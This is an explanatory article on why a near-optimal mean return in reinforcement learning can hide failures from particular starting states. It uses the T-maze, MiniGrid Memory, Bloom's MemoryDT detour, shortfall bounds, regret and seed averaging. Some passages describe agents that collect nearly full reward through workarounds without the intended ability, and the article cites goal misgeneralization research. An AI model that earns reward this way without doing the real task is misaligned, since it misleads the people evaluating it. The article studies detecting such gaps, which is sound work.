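# Detecting incomplete task learning in reinforcement learning agents whose mean reward looks near-optimal

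## Starting states, mean return and memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a maze, a video game, a simulated robot or a conversation with a user. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Some policies fix one action for each situation, while others assign a probability to every action and sample from these probabilities. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that the agent collects more reward.

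Many tasks are divided into episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state or a time limit. The environment then resets, and the agent's memory normally resets with it. Episodes can begin differently, as when a maze program moves the goal or a card game deals a new hand. The starting state, s, is the full configuration of the environment when an episode begins, including anything the agent cannot see. The start distribution, μ, gives the probability μ(s) that an episode begins in state s.

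The return of an episode is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the second, and the discount factor γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. Only the immediate reward counts if γ = 0. All rewards count equally if γ = 1, which is a safe choice when episodes have a known finite length. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, after 15 steps and about 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route only mildly. An agent that makes a needless two-step detour in every episode loses about 2% of its return, which is easy to miss in a noisy plot.

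For a given policy, V(s) is the expected return of an episode that begins in s. The expectation covers the policy's own random choices and any chance events in the environment after the start. In a simulator an evaluator can estimate V(s) directly, by setting the environment to s, running the policy many times and averaging the returns. The mean return J weights each of these values by how often its starting state comes up:

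J = Σ μ(s) V(s),

where the sum runs over all starting states. Murphy's survey defines the optimal policy as the one that makes this average as large as possible, and J (or an estimate of it) is also what most papers report. It is a single number, whereas V has a separate value for every starting state, so very different sets of values can produce the same J.

### The T-maze and the need for memory

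In a Markov decision process, the current observation contains everything relevant to choosing an action, so a reactive policy, which uses only that observation, can be optimal. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the environment's state is hidden from the agent, and two situations that require different actions may look identical. A good policy must then depend on the history of observations and actions, or on a summary of that history, called the agent's memory.

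The standard small example is the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with an arm on each side. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker trained agents on a grid version. The goal is out of sight, either north or south of the junction, and the agent receives a code at the entrance, 011 or 110, indicating which. The agent then observes 101 in every corridor square and 010 at the junction, wherever the goal is. A correct turn earns 4, a wrong turn earns −0.1, and either ends the episode. The entrance code is a cue, an observation early in an episode that determines which later action is right.

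This maze has two starting states, which *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) writes as (Up, (0,0)) and (Down, (0,0)). The agent starts on the same square in both, and only the position of the treasure differs. A description of the start that left out the treasure's position would merge two situations with opposite solutions. The usual start distribution gives each state probability one half, as in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025).

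*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) calculates the expected return with and without memory in a version of this task that gives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct arm and small penalties for delays on the way. The optimal policy has an expected return of 1.0. Without memory, a policy that acts only on the current observation has to guess at the junction, so its expected return is at best 0.5. A policy that always turns up has V = 1 in one starting state and V = 0 in the other, while a policy that picks a direction by coin flip has V = 0.5 in both. J is 0.5 for both policies, so an evaluator who looked only at J could not tell whether a policy succeeds reliably from one starting state or from neither.

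The simplest remedy is a sliding window, which gives the policy the last m observations instead of only the latest one. The window must be at least as long as the corridor, but in general the number of samples needed for learning grows exponentially with m, as Onno Eberhard explains in *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (AIhub, 2025). The article proposes a running average of past observations, in which the cue fades along the corridor without vanishing. If old observations fade slowly enough from the average, the number of samples needed to learn the T-maze grows only polynomially with the corridor's length.

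Most agents in the literature use one of two kinds of neural network instead. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step it combines the old state with the new observation to compute an action and an updated state. Training has to shape the weights so that the state stores the cue and keeps it through the corridor. Bakker used a recurrent design called LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates control when information enters a memory cell, when it affects the output and when the cell clears. A transformer keeps the recent observations and actions themselves, up to a fixed number called the context window, and learns which of them to use at each step. If the cue has dropped out of the window, a transformer without additional memory cannot recover it.

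Ni and colleagues compared transformer and LSTM agents, using a context window long enough to hold the whole episode. The transformer agents solved T-mazes that required remembering an observation from up to 1,500 steps earlier. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where their mean return fell below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Forgetting the observation doesn't fully explain this result, because an agent that forgot it could still average 0.5 by guessing.

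An agent that can store a cue may still not learn to use it, or even to look at it. In the MiniGrid memory task, a relative of the T-maze, the agent sees an object in a chamber, walks to a junction and must turn towards the matching object (*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, 2024). In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) narrowed the agent's field of view so that it had to seek out the first object. Three of their memory networks, including an LSTM, then averaged success rates of 0.49 to 0.50, which is chance. Adding a reward for novel observations within an episode raised the same three networks' success rates by 0.42 to 0.48, which shows that their architectures were adequate and that the agents had lacked an incentive to collect the information.

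*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the T-maze to an "Endless T-Maze" that joins several corridors in a row. Each corridor has a new cue that makes the previous one useless, so the agent must overwrite its memory as well as retain it. Other tasks keep a single cue but have more starting states, such as a small gridworld memory task with four.

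### How training raises the mean return

Policy-gradient methods raise J by many small adjustments to the network's weights. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. For each action it took, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better the return is after that action than the policy's average return from the same point. It then changes the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. Without discounting, the direction of the change is

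∇J = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) Aₜ ],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ after history hₜ, and Aₜ is the advantage.

Two common algorithms are advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A2C trains a critic alongside the policy to predict the return. It calculates the advantage as the reward plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next step, minus its prediction for the current step. PPO uses each batch for several updates. To keep the policy from moving too far on one batch, it removes the incentive to push an action's probability further once the ratio of new to old probability has left a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours.

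Episodes in a batch begin in states drawn from μ, so the gradient is a weighted average over starting states, ∇J = Σ μ(s) ∇V(s). A starting state that comes up once in a hundred episodes has a weight of one hundredth. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied an idealised setting where the agent observes everything, the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and the gradients are exact. They proved that gradient ascent on the mean return leads to an optimal policy. But for ordinary gradient methods, their bound on the number of updates grows when the training distribution gives little weight to states that an optimal policy visits often, and they proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. The guarantee does not carry over to a recurrent network in a partially observable maze, which satisfies none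 of these assumptions.

Most implementations add an entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy at a given step, −Σ π(a) log π(a), is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The algorithm adds a small multiple of this entropy to the quantity it maximises, which keeps the choice of actions somewhat random. This is useful because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the gradient can become vanishingly small when a policy is almost deterministic and still wrong, so that learning nearly stops. (Their own proof uses a related penalty, the log barrier, instead of the entropy bonus.) However, a policy that still acts at random now and then scores below what its preferred actions would earn, so researchers often evaluate the agent greedily, always taking the action it rates highest.

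Chance also enters training through the initial weights, the sequence of starting states and the sampling of actions. The training seed is the number that fixes all of these for one run. Two runs with the same code and settings but different seeds can end with quite different policies. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports T-maze results seed by seed, for networks trained to imitate an expert rather than to earn reward. A seed counted as a success only if the network's memory retained the cue at every corridor step and its turn at the junction was exact. For one setting with a two-valued cue, all 8 seeds succeeded in corridors of 5 and 10 cells, 7 did at 20 cells, 3 at 40 and 5 at 80. With only eight seeds, the rise from 3 to 5 may be due to chance, but the results do show that one successful run at length 40 would be weak evidence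 that the next would succeed.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots the mean return, or the share of successful episodes, against the amount of training. Typically the curve climbs and then flattens. If it stays flat close to the best attainable return, researchers tend to call the task solved, though they share no common threshold for this. Bakker counted a run as successful when the agent turned the correct way in over 80% of cases, with its random action selection still switched on. With two equally likely cues, an agent that was always correct for one and correct 62% of the time for the other would pass at 81%. Bakker adds that in practice the successful agents made the correct turn every time under greedy selection, so the threshold probably did little harm in that task.

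More recent protocols are more careful about noise. Malegaonkar and colleagues run 20 greedy evaluation episodes at each checkpoint, average the success rate over the last fifth of the checkpoints, and report the mean and standard deviation over 10 seeds. This gives a steadier estimate of overall performance, but it averages over both starting states and seeds. Suppose ten T-maze runs have a mean success rate of 0.75. Five seeds may have learned the task perfectly while five still guess, or all ten may be right every time for one cue and half the time for the other. The standard deviation over seeds would distinguish these cases, because it is large in the first and close to zero in the second, but it would not show that the agents in the second case do worse on one cue.

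Bakker found a case of this kind in another experiment in the same paper. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, and the controls were reversed in one of two modes. An input indicated the mode only during the first second of the episode. Two of the ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both modes. The other eight balanced it for hundreds or thousands of time steps in both, which shows that they remembered the mode, but most of them were optimal in one mode and only good in the other. Bakker gives no separate scores for the two modes, so the size of the difference is unknown.

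In a T-maze with two equally likely starting states, an agent that always fails from one of them loses half of the attainable return, so its mean return makes the failure obvious. If every starting state has nonzero probability and a single policy can be optimal from all of them, a mean return exactly at its maximum rules out failure from any of them. Trained agents usually have a mean return slightly below the maximum. What does a near-optimal mean return imply about performance from each starting state?

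## How a near-optimal average can hide a gap

How much the mean return reveals about a starting state depends on how often episodes begin there and how much return the agent loses when they do. A gridworld memory task with four starting states is small enough to calculate both by hand. One transformer that learned this task takes a detour when it starts in one of them.

### The MiniGrid Memory task

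MiniGrid is a collection of small grid environments in which an agent turns, moves forward and handles objects. In its memory task, the agent has to remember the object in the starting room and turn towards the matching one at a junction. According to Farama's official documentation page, *Memory*, the episode ends with a reward if the agent reaches the matching object, and without one if it reaches the other object or runs out of time.

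Joseph Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, used a version with four starting states. The cue is either a key or a ball, and the junction has either the key on the left and the ball on the right, or the reverse. The agent always starts on the same square, facing down the corridor with the cue on its left. Other versions have more starting states. The one in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* places the agent at a random position in the corridor, so each combination of cue and arrangement gives a separate starting state for every possible position.

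The agent needs to know both the cue and the arrangement to choose the correct turn. If the cue is a key, the agent should turn left when the key is on the left and right when it is on the right. A ball cue reverses both turns. Bloom's follow-up post, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), describes this as an exclusive or (XOR), a function of two yes-or-no facts that is true when exactly one of them holds. Here, the agent should turn left if exactly one of "the cue is a key" and "the ball is on the left" is true, and right otherwise.

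A rule that ignores either fact is correct in two of the four starting states. A rule that compares a weighted sum of the two facts with a threshold can be correct in three, but never in all four. A network can therefore get most of this task right with a simpler function than the task requires. At the junction, the agent sees both objects but no longer sees the cue, so it only has to remember the cue.

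### MemoryDT looks back

Bloom's network, MemoryDT, is a decision transformer, a type of network trained on recordings of another agent's episodes. It learns to predict the next action from recent observations, recent actions and the "reward-to-go", the reward still to come in the recording. When the network acts for itself, the user sets the reward-to-go. MemoryDT heads for the matching object when this value is high and usually heads for the wrong one when it is zero.

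The recordings came from an agent with a recurrent network, which Bloom trained with PPO until it reliably solved the task. In a third of the 24,000 episodes, actions were sampled from the agent's usual probabilities. The rest used a temperature of 5, which flattens the probabilities and makes unlikely actions much more common. MemoryDT learned to imitate this reinforcement learning agent and never learned from reward itself. The post lists a comparison of the two as future work, so whether the PPO-trained agent behaves the same way is an open question.

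With a reward-to-go of about 0.9, MemoryDT takes the direct route in three of the four starting states. It walks forward four times, turns at the junction and steps to the target. In the fourth, the cue is a key, the key is on the left and the ball is on the right. MemoryDT turns right twice at the junction, which leaves it facing back down the corridor with the cue in view. It then turns right once more and walks to the key. Three right turns have the same effect as one left turn, so the detour adds exactly two steps, and the episode still succeeds.

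MemoryDT probably had not lost the cue, because its context window covers nine time steps and it reaches the junction after four moves, when the opening observation is still in the window. When Bloom set the reward-to-go to zero in the same starting state, MemoryDT turned towards the ball 88% of the time, which suggests that the cue did influence its choice. The follow-up, which examines the network's internal features, also reports that MemoryDT does not fully implement the XOR, and the failure it describes involves the same arrangement of objects. These findings don't explain why the network looks back. The high-temperature recordings include episodes in which the agent strayed and recovered, so MemoryDT may have copied a recovery. It may also have copied a habit of the PPO-trained agent, which according to Bloom took some useless actions because of the entropy bonus.

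Bloom examined one network by stepping through episodes in an interactive viewer and following the network's highest-rated action, so the post shows that a network can behave this way but not how often networks do. The post doesn't give a success rate for each starting state. Overall, Bloom concluded that MemoryDT solves the task close to optimally when the reward-to-go is high, and the task's own reward supports that conclusion.

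### What the look back costs

A successful episode earns 1 − 0.9 × steps/limit, where the limit is the number of steps after which the episode times out. *The act of remembering* (2020), a study of memory in partially observable environments, gives a limit of 245 for the 7×7 version of the task. Malegaonkar and colleagues used the 13×13 version with a limit of 845. Both limits are five times the square of the grid's width.

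With a limit of 245 steps, an agent earns 1 − 0.9 × 6/245, or 0.978, for finishing in six steps and 0.971 for finishing in eight. If the four starting states are equally likely, an agent that looks back in one of them has a mean return of 0.976, only 0.0018 below the best possible.

Bloom's own limit was probably shorter. The follow-up post gives 0.892 as the highest reward an optimal policy would receive, and six steps earn exactly 0.892 if the limit is 50. Neither post states the limit, but *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, the documentation for Bloom's code, lists it among the PPO training script's settings. With a limit of 50, eight steps earn 0.856, and looking back in one of the four starting states lowers the mean by 0.009, almost five times as much as the same behavior does under the longer limit.

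| Cue | Objects at the junction | Correct turn | MemoryDT's steps | Return, limit 245 | Return, limit 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key left, ball right | Left | 8 (looks back) | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Key | Ball left, key right | Right | 6 | 0.978 | 0.892 |
| Ball | Key left, ball right | Right | 6 | 0.978 | 0.892 |
| Ball | Ball left, key right | Left | 6 | 0.978 | 0.892 |
| Mean | | | 6.5 | 0.976 | 0.883 |

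If an agent takes n extra steps from a starting state s that has probability μ(s), its mean return falls by 0.9nμ(s)/L, where L is the step limit. With the 95-step limit in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, for example, two extra steps in a quarter of the episodes would lower the mean return by 0.0047.

A loss of 0.0018 in mean reward is too small to see on a learning curve. If the agent also turned the wrong way by accident in 1% of its episodes, those mistakes would lower it by 0.0098, more than five times as much. The look back doesn't affect the success rate, because the agent reaches the correct object every time. Mean episode length is a better measure because it rises from 6 steps to 6.5, about 8%.

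### When the agent fails outright

If the agent simply turned the wrong way in the fourth starting state, its success rate would drop to 75% and its mean return, with the limit of 245, would drop from 0.978 to 0.733. Few researchers would call that solved, but as in the T-maze, the average doesn't show where the problem is. With the default 7×7 view and no reward for novelty, the LSTM agents of Malegaonkar and colleagues reached a mean success rate of 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.22 over seeds, and that average doesn't show where the problem is either.

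A single failing starting state is harder to notice when there are more starting states. Six independent yes-or-no features give 64 combinations. If all 64 are equally likely and the agent always fails from one but succeeds from the rest, it succeeds in 98.4% of episodes. Malegaonkar and colleagues ran 20 evaluation episodes at each checkpoint. With randomly chosen starting states, that many episodes would miss the failing one about 73% of the time.

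Randomness in the agent's actions also makes a gap harder to detect. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) trained small agents to find a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a fast reimplementation of MiniGrid-style worlds, and tested each agent once on each of 64 maps. It estimated the noise from action sampling by replaying the same networks with new random numbers. For LSTM agents with a mean success rate of 84%, the estimate implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points for one evaluation. Always failing on one map lowers an otherwise successful agent's success rate by only 1.6 points. The noise would be smaller for an agent close to 100%, but testing once on each map would still be a poor way to find one that the agent always fails.

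The maps in Reveron-Fonseca's experiment also differed greatly in difficulty. A small network without memory succeeded in 58.9% of test episodes, but the variance estimates imply that its success rate varied between maps with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. That agent's average already showed that it was far from optimal. When the average is close to the maximum, success rates can vary less between maps, and the largest possible variation can be calculated.

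### The largest gap that an average permits

The shortfall d(s) of a starting state is the best policy's expected return from s minus the agent's, where the best policy is the one with the highest mean return. Averaging over the start distribution gives the mean shortfall,

ε = Σ μ(s) d(s),

which is also the difference between the best attainable J and the agent's J.

Suppose that no shortfall is negative. Every term in the sum is then zero or more, so no single term can exceed the total. Therefore μ(s) d(s) ≤ ε, and

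d(s) ≤ ε/μ(s).

The two sides are equal if the agent matches the best policy everywhere except in s, as in the look back example. With μ(s) = 1/4 and ε = 0.0018, the bound is about 0.0073, exactly the return lost by taking eight steps instead of six. A permanent wrong turn would reduce the return by 0.978, so the bound rules it out. The agent could fail in at most 0.75% of the episodes from any one starting state. For this small task, a mean return of 0.976 is strong evidence that the agent reaches the right object from all four starting states, though it could still take an inefficient route.

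For a rarer starting state, with μ(s) = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 10. If returns lie between 0 and 1, no shortfall can exceed 1, so this bound excludes nothing. The agent could fail every time from ten such states and have a mean shortfall of 0.01. In general, with returns in this range, a mean shortfall of ε cannot rule out complete failure from any starting state whose probability is ε or less.

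The same reasoning applies to a group of starting states. If the agent's shortfall is at least t in states with total probability P, those states contribute at least tP to the mean shortfall, so P ≤ ε/t. This is Markov's inequality. With ε = 0.01, starting states in which the agent loses at least 0.5 account for at most 2% of episodes. A user whose episodes come from the same start distribution may find that acceptable, but the 2% limit doesn't apply to a user whose episodes mostly begin in those states.

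Negative shortfalls weaken the bound, and they can occur when the best policy has to compromise between starting states. In a T-maze without a cue, always turning up and always turning down have the same mean return. If the best policy is taken to be always turning up and the agent always turns down, the agent's shortfall is 1 when the treasure is up and −1 when it is down. Its mean shortfall is therefore zero, even though it always fails from one of the two starting states.

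A milder case arises in the narrow-view task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, where an agent has to spend steps finding the cue. If the reward falls with time, an agent that skips the search and always turns left beats the best policy whenever left happens to be correct. Those gains offset part of its losses elsewhere. If no shortfall is below −b, the bound becomes

d(s) ≤ (ε + (1 − μ(s)) b)/μ(s).

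In Bloom's version of the task, the agent sees the cue from its first square and can finish in six steps from every starting state. No policy can do better from any of them, so b is zero and the simpler bound holds.

Both formulas require the best attainable J. In MiniGrid Memory, an evaluator can find it by counting squares, but in most environments it is unknown. The evaluator also has only an estimate of the agent's J, and dividing by a small μ(s) magnifies any error in ε, so using an upper confidence limit for ε is safer.

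### Rare starting states, workarounds and easy reward

Each starting state contributes μ(s) d(s), its probability times its shortfall, to the mean shortfall. A gap can stay hidden because μ(s) is small, as with one failing state among 64 or a state that comes up once in a thousand episodes. The shortfall from that state may still be as large as the reward allows, so an evaluator who runs the agent from it will see the failure at once, but it is hard to know which state to try.

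A workaround hides a gap when it keeps d(s) small, because the agent then earns almost the same reward without the ability that the task was meant to require. In MiniGrid Memory with a limit of 245 steps, an agent could take 27 steps, more than four times the shortest route, and still earn 0.90. The workaround need not be limited to a rare starting state, since looking back in all four starting states would lower the agent's mean return by only 0.0073. If the reward is a flat 1 for success, as in one variant that Malegaonkar and colleagues used, a detour lowers the return only through discounting, by about 0.2% for two extra steps at their discount factor of 0.999.

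In a recent experiment by Reveron-Fonseca, memory contributed much less to a good score than it first appeared. The agent sees a 5×5 patch of the grid in front of it and has 32 steps to pick up the red ball. The reward has the same form as in MiniGrid. Over 30 seeds, LSTM agents had a success rate 25 percentage points higher than a small memory-free network, so an observer might conclude that the LSTM agents remembered what they had seen.

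Reveron-Fonseca then gave the current time step to a memory-free network the same size as the LSTM. On 64 new maps, this network succeeded in 91.7% of episodes, compared with 65.1% without the time step and 95.0% for the LSTM. Erasing the LSTM's hidden state at every step reduced its success rate to 67.0%, and adding the time step to a network trained that way raised the rate to 91.5%. Most of the LSTM's advantage therefore came from keeping track of time. It is unresolved whether the last few percentage points came from remembering the map or from tracking time more accurately.

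Reveron-Fonseca suggests that the clock, unlike the look back, helps mainly during training. The reward falls with time, so the same view is worth less later in an episode. A critic with no information about the time has to predict one value for both moments, which makes the advantage estimates worse. If so, the clock need not give the agent a substitute way to reach the ball. The experiment covers one task, one algorithm and small networks, and Reveron-Fonseca added some of the comparisons after seeing earlier results. Still, the differences are large, and nobody looking only at the LSTM's 95% would have seen them.

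Shortfalls also stay small when most of the reward comes from parts of the task that the agent can already do. This does not happen in MiniGrid Memory, where reaching the junction earns nothing, but it can happen in TinyReproduce, another task in the study by Malegaonkar and colleagues. The agent receives ten symbols one at a time and then has to repeat them in reverse order. In one variant, it earns 0.1 for each correct symbol, and the first mistake ends the episode. The symbol it has to remember longest comes last and accounts for only a tenth of the total reward.

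Suppose that each symbol has four equally likely values and that an agent repeats nine symbols perfectly but always gives the same answer for the tenth. Its mean return is 0.925, yet it completes only a quarter of the sequences. Three quarters of episodes begin in a state from which the agent fails, but each failure lowers the return by only 0.1.

Malegaonkar and colleagues score the task by exact recall, the proportion of sequences that the agent repeats without a mistake, so this agent would score 0.25. In the variant that gives a reward for each symbol, their LSTM agents scored 0.91 and their RetNet agents, which use a different kind of memory network, scored 0.00. Exact recall also loses information, because an agent that scores 0.00 could have any return from 0 to 0.9.

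Measuring the return separately for each starting state exposes a rare failure, but it may not expose a workaround or a small missing part of the task. Detecting those requires a measure closer to the ability in question, such as episode length in MiniGrid or exact recall in TinyReproduce. A fixed threshold for the shortfall can also be misleading. The look back lowers the return by 0.0073 when the limit is 245 steps and by 0.036 when it is 50, so an evaluator who accepts any shortfall below 0.01 would catch it only with the shorter limit.

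## What counts as incomplete learning, and what only resembles it

Whether an agent has learned a task completely depends on which starting states count and how large a shortfall is acceptable. Let S be a set of starting states and τ a tolerance, measured in units of return. A policy is a full solution on S if

d(s) ≤ τ for every s in S.

A policy is a partial solution on S if its mean shortfall ε is at most τ but d(s) exceeds τ for at least one s in S. If ε exceeds τ, the policy has not solved the task even on average. S normally contains every starting state with nonzero probability under the start distribution, in which case every policy falls into exactly one of these categories.

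A tolerance is easier to justify when it is defined in terms of the task than when it is just a number. In MiniGrid Memory, it could be the return lost by one wasted step. MemoryDT's look back wastes two steps in one of four starting states, which exceeds that tolerance, so MemoryDT is a partial solution whatever the step limit. The average waste is only half a step if the four states are equally likely.

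S has to contain individual starting states, because averages over groups can hide the same gaps. If an evaluator grouped MiniGrid Memory's starting states by cue, the two states with a key would average one wasted step, which is within the tolerance, so the evaluator would miss the look back.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set a similar standard. They require the value of the agent's policy to be within a small margin of the optimal value in every state of a specified set. They also require the agent to predict its own return accurately, which it can fail to do even when it acts well.

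These definitions depend only on return. An agent that relies on a workaround everywhere therefore counts as a full solution if the workaround lowers its return by less than τ, even when the agent lacks the ability the designer wanted to test.

### Starting states that the agent cannot tell apart

Consider a T-maze without a cue, where the target is on the left in 60% of episodes and on the right in the rest. A correct turn earns 1, a wrong turn earns 0, and either ends the episode. Nothing that the agent observes before the turn depends on the target, so it must turn left with the same probability, p, in both starting states. Its mean return is

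J = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is largest when p = 1. Always turning left is therefore optimal, with J = 0.6, although it fails every time the target is on the right. Memory cannot help, because there is nothing to remember. An evaluator who looked at success rates alone would see 100% from one starting state and 0% from the other and might report a gap in learning. The shortfall, however, is zero in both, because the agent is doing exactly what the best policy does.

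The example also violates the assumption that no shortfall is negative. Suppose an agent turns left only 90% of the time. Its shortfall is 0.1 when the target is on the left and −0.1 when the target is on the right, because there the agent sometimes succeeds and the best policy never does. The mean shortfall is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The simple bound ε/μ(s) would then limit the shortfall on the left to 0.02/0.6 ≈ 0.033, a third of its true value.

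Comparing the agent with the best policy for each individual starting state avoids negative values. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines regret this way. If the agent can observe which starting state it is in, the mean regret equals the mean shortfall, because one policy can be optimal in every state. If it can't, the mean regret also includes a part that no policy can remove. In the T-maze without a cue, always turning left has a regret of 0 when the reward is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. The mean regret is 0.4 and no policy can lower it, so an agent can have a large regret even when it has nothing left to learn.

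*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of such T-mazes with a reward of 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. An agent that chooses by coin flip has an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze, and more training would not improve its return in both. In the 60/40 maze, a coin flip has a regret of 0.5 in both starting states. Someone who wanted to limit worst-case regret might prefer that to always turning left, even though it lowers the mean return from 0.6 to 0.5.

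When defining a full solution, it is simplest to merge starting states that no policy can tell apart. The two halves of the 60/40 maze then become one starting state with a best value of 0.6. An agent that turns left with probability p has a shortfall of 0.2(1 − p), which is never negative.

Merging the two starting states is justified only if no sequence of actions would reveal the difference soon enough for the agent to use it. In the narrow-view task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, the agent can go and look for the cue, so an evaluator who merged the cues would miss the failure that the task can expose. In a small deterministic grid, an evaluator can check whether merging is justified by playing the same action sequences from both starting states and comparing the observations.

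An agent may also see the cue but have an architecture that can't retain it, as when a sliding window is shorter than the corridor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow for such limits by measuring the agent's shortfall against the best policy in a restricted set. If the set contains only policies that the architecture can represent, the shortfall shows whether training found the best of them. If it contains every policy that uses the full history, the shortfall shows whether the agent solves the task. A memory-free agent that guesses in a T-maze with a cue has no shortfall against the first set and a large one against the second.

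### Random failure and differences between training seeds

Two agents can have the same success rate when only one has learned the whole task. If there are 64 equally likely starting states, an agent that always fails from one of them and never from the others succeeds as often as an agent that fails at random with probability 1/64 from every state. If success earns 1 and the tolerance is 0.05, the second agent is a full solution because its expected return is only 0.016 below optimal from each starting state. The first is a partial solution because its shortfall is 1 from the state where it always fails.

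A policy that falls short by the same amount in every starting state cannot be a partial solution under the definition above. Its mean shortfall equals its shortfall in each state, so the mean cannot be within the tolerance while the shortfall in any state exceeds it. With a tolerance of 0.01, neither agent in the example would have solved the task even on average.

If an agent fails at random because it samples its actions, the greedy version of its network may be a full solution even when the sampled version is not. Failures that even the best policy can't avoid don't add to the shortfall. For example, if a slippery floor makes the best policy fall in 5% of episodes, those falls lower both the best policy's value and the agent's, so they cancel out. Because an evaluator sees only a finite number of episodes, measuring success for each starting state raises the statistical problem of telling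 an unlucky run from a real gap.

Averaging over training seeds can make a real gap look like random failure. Suppose four training runs on MiniGrid Memory produce four agents, each of which always fails from a different one of the four starting states and always succeeds from the other three. The average success rate over seeds is then 75% from every starting state, the same as if each agent failed at random a quarter of the time. The definitions therefore apply to one trained policy at a time. A table with a row for each seed and a column for each starting state would show the pattern.

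Different seeds may leave different gaps. When an objective rates several policies equally, chance and the initial weights typically determine which one training reaches, as Beukman and colleagues remark about policies with the same worst-case regret. The same applies to the mean return, since two policies that fail from different but equally likely and equally valuable starting states have the same J. Some failures do recur across several seeds, as they did in the agents that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The share of seeds that end in a full solution measures how reliable the training method is, and even when that share is low, some of the agents may have no gap.

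### Failure outside the start distribution

An agent may also do badly in states where its episodes never begin. Witty and colleagues divided states into those the agent usually visits, those it could reach by acting differently, and those no policy could reach from the normal start. Their agents always started from the same configuration of Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points for covering line segments of a grid while avoiding enemies.

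In one example, marking a single segment as already covered cut a trained agent's score about tenfold, even though the change left the agent, if anything, closer to finishing the level. When Witty and colleagues marked one to four segments, or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost before covering any segment. Other agents trained on these two modified versions earned 77% and 90% of the normal score, so the modifications had not made the game much harder. But an agent trained with some enemies removed earned only 14% of the normal score, so a low score in that version is weak evidence of what the original agent had failed to learn.

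Amidar had a single starting state, so the mean shortfall equalled the individual shortfall and a partial solution was impossible. The agent's collapse in the modified states was a failure to generalise. It would count as incomplete learning only if the evaluator had included those states in S.

More recent robot policies show a similar difference on a larger scale. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Every policy succeeded in at least 85.17% of trials from the standard starts. The researchers then replayed recorded actions that had led a robot into trouble, such as a lost grasp or a displaced object, and let each policy continue from there with the same instruction and a fresh allowance of steps. π0.5 did best in these trials, completing 64.40%, compared with 94.17% from the standard starts. UnifoLM, which had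 the highest success rate from the standard starts, fell from 98.83% to 48.00%.

The size of the drop depends on how the researchers chose the recovery points. They kept a situation only if four screening policies, all from the six tested, succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. Of the 200 LIBERO test situations, 127 came from random disturbances to a policy's actions and 31 from human operators, so the rates do not estimate how often a robot recovers in normal use. Most of the situations were solvable, though. Choosing the most successful of the six policies for each situation in hindsight gives a recovery rate of 91.80%, which is somewhat inflated because it uses the highest of several noisy estimates.

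UnifoLM's 98.83% already includes the effects of the policy's own mistakes from the standard starts. Poor recovery lowers that figure only in runs where the policy needs to recover. When something else puts the robot in a state it must recover from, such as a person bumping the table, poor recovery becomes important and recovery points belong in S.

Performance from the usual starts can fall while performance from other starts improves. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a π0.5 policy on human demonstrations of how to recover from its own failures. Within 1,200 steps, the new policy recovered from held-out failures 29.4 percentage points more often than a control given the same amount of further training on ordinary demonstrations. In an exploratory test from ordinary starts, the new policy's success rate was 30.0 points lower than the original policy's.

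Equal performance from the training starts also does not imply equal performance elsewhere. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares agents trained from 40 starting states and tested from 40 new ones. Agents that learned from a more varied store of past experience did better in the new states, even though returns during training hardly differed between agents.

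### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

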